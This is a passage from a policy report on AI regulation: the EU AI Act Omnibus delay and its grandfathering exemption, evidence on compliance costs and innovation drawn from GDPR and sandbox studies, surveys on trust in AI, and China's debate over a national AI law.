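The amendment gives two main reasons for the high-risk delay: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities and assessment bodies. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what counted as adequate data quality or human oversight, and perhaps redo the work later.

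The lack of standards and authorities is a good reason for some delay, but public bodies and standards organisations were mainly responsible for putting them in place. The delay harms the people the rules would have protected. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased system in 2027 will not benefit from data quality duties that should have applied from August 2026. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but were concerned about postponing the main high-risk rules. More than 100 civil society organisations had earlier called the wider package of digital reforms a rollback of fundamental rights.

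The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The original law had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to use it. The exemption may also discourage companies from improving a system, since a major redesign would make it subject to the full duties.

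Companies that had prepared on time lost out too, because they had paid for work that their competitors could now postpone. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards were ready, with the new dates as a final deadline. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for. But if lawmakers postponed the duties again, companies would learn to wait for the next delay instead of preparing.

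The added prohibitions show how a law can set a red line without banning a whole technology. The European Union says the bans should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or edit images. Authorities can still generate illegal material to test whether a system's safeguards work. The EU was willing to move quickly when it considered the harm clear and severe, giving companies only about four months to prepare.

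The Omnibus loosened the Act, but it also gave the AI Office power to inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises and to impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate.

### Whether safety rules block development

The argument that safety rules block development depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the rules are expensive, the expense changes what firms build, and what society loses as a result is worth more than the harm it avoids.

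#### What compliance costs

In 2021, the Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total would be between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

A company may also need a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for controlling how it designs and tests its products. The study behind the Commission's estimate put the cost of creating one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. A company with 50 high-risk products could spread the initial cost and pay at most €6,600 for each. A start-up with one product would pay more than the product is worth. People disagree about whether the Act is expensive mostly because they are thinking of different companies.

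The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The calculation used estimates from an earlier study, whose researchers replied that the think tank had applied their highest cost, 17%, to all AI spending. The cost applies only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and many companies already did some of the required work. If 10% of spending is on high-risk systems, a 17% extra cost on that part raises total spending by only 1.7%.

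All these figures are forecasts for an early draft that had no rules on general-purpose models. They probably underestimate the cost of uncertainty, since the EU later found the burden heavier than expected.

SB 53 should cost the companies it covers much less relative to their size. The economist Will Rinehart used language models to estimate that New York's similar RAISE Act would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work from an affected company in the first year. At $200 an hour, that is at most $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. The estimate is rough and leaves out the cost of delaying a launch, but even ten times that amount would be small for such a company.

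#### What firms build

The best evidence on the second claim comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after that date. It subtracts the American change from the European one to remove trends that affected both. Relative to the US, the number of deals a week in Europe fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

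These effects are large, but the study covers only the first few months. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law, and anything else that affected only Europe at that time would influence the result.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The paper estimates that the law would reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Because the store is global, the study had no comparable group of unaffected apps and relied heavily on the change over time.

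The GDPR findings are a serious warning about high-risk rules, which can apply to a small firm with one product, but they are much less relevant to duties on frontier developers. An app may cost very little to make, so a few thousand euros of legal work can be enough to stop someone from releasing it. Training a model above the EU's compute trigger costs so much that the same legal work would hardly affect the decision. The GDPR also applies to almost every firm that handles personal data in Europe, while the rules for frontier models cover a small number of companies. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, for which the evidence of economic harm is strongest, and kept the duties on frontier developers.

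Regulation can also help firms raise money. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied Britain's financial sandbox. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The regulator chose the participants, so they might have done better anyway. But the results held up when early entrants were compared with firms that entered later, and with similar firms that never took part.

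They found signs that the sandbox gave investors better information about the firms and reduced regulatory costs or uncertainty. AI start-ups would probably benefit less, because a sandbox brings a financial firm closer to the licence it often needs before it can trade, and most AI companies need no licence. The effect might carry over best to medical AI, which does need approval. Money raised also doesn't measure safety, or even useful innovation.

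#### What society loses and gains

None of these studies shows that the regulation did more harm than good. Janßen and colleagues estimated what consumers lost when apps disappeared, but did not put a value on privacy. If the missing apps mostly collected data without permission, their loss may have been partly what the law intended.

For severe AI risks, whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs depends on probabilities that nobody knows. A rule that costs €1 billion a year pays for itself if it reduces the annual chance of a €200 billion disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points. If it reduces the chance by only 0.05 points, it costs ten times what it saves on average.

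Supporters of regulation argue that clear rules can also speed up adoption. A hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic system if it knows what tests the system has passed and who pays when it fails. Wen Yuheng similarly argues that companies that voluntarily follow Framework 3.0 should earn more trust from users. The British sandbox results support the part of this argument about uncertainty.

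The evidence on trust is more mixed. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 70% thought AI needed regulation. Only 46% were willing to trust it, yet 66% used it regularly. Lack of trust has not stopped people from using chatbots. It may matter more for decisions about medical treatment or credit, where mistakes do more harm and the person affected often cannot choose whether AI is used.

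### China's debate and its planned law

Chinese policy officially gives equal weight to development and safety, which leaves open what officials should do when the two conflict. Contributors to the 2024 collection disagreed about this. Yang Jianjun called safety the precondition for long-term development and wanted it written into the purposes of an AI law, but warned that excessive control would stifle the technology. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue thought the law's first aim should be to promote innovation, which they said scholars often neglected. Zhang Linghan quoted the phrase "failing to develop is the greatest insecurity", from a 2023 speech by Premier Li Qiang.

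Their practical proposals are closer than these positions suggest, because both drafts concentrate the burden on a small part of the industry. Zhang's draft would place heavier duties on "critical AI", such as AI in important infrastructure and sufficiently capable foundation models, and exempt research and free open-source AI. Zhou Hui works on a competing draft, a newer version of the Model Law, which would require permits for activities on a negative list. Services outside the list would not have to file until they had enough users.

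Zhou also proposes tax credits for companies that invest in safety. This is one of the few measures that would lower the cost of compliance without reducing protection, but taxpayers would have to fund it, and officials would need to check that companies did not relabel ordinary spending as safety work.

The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Meanwhile, the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. This provision commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026), the law scholar Zou Xuegeng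 argues that the provision treats AI neither purely as a danger nor as a field exempt from regulation. But the provision does not establish whether development or safety should come first, and it sets no specific tests or limits for developers.

The five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for giving new kinds of business quick market access and for experimenting with sandboxes, according to Yang Jinhui. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. By early December, China still had no comprehensive AI law.
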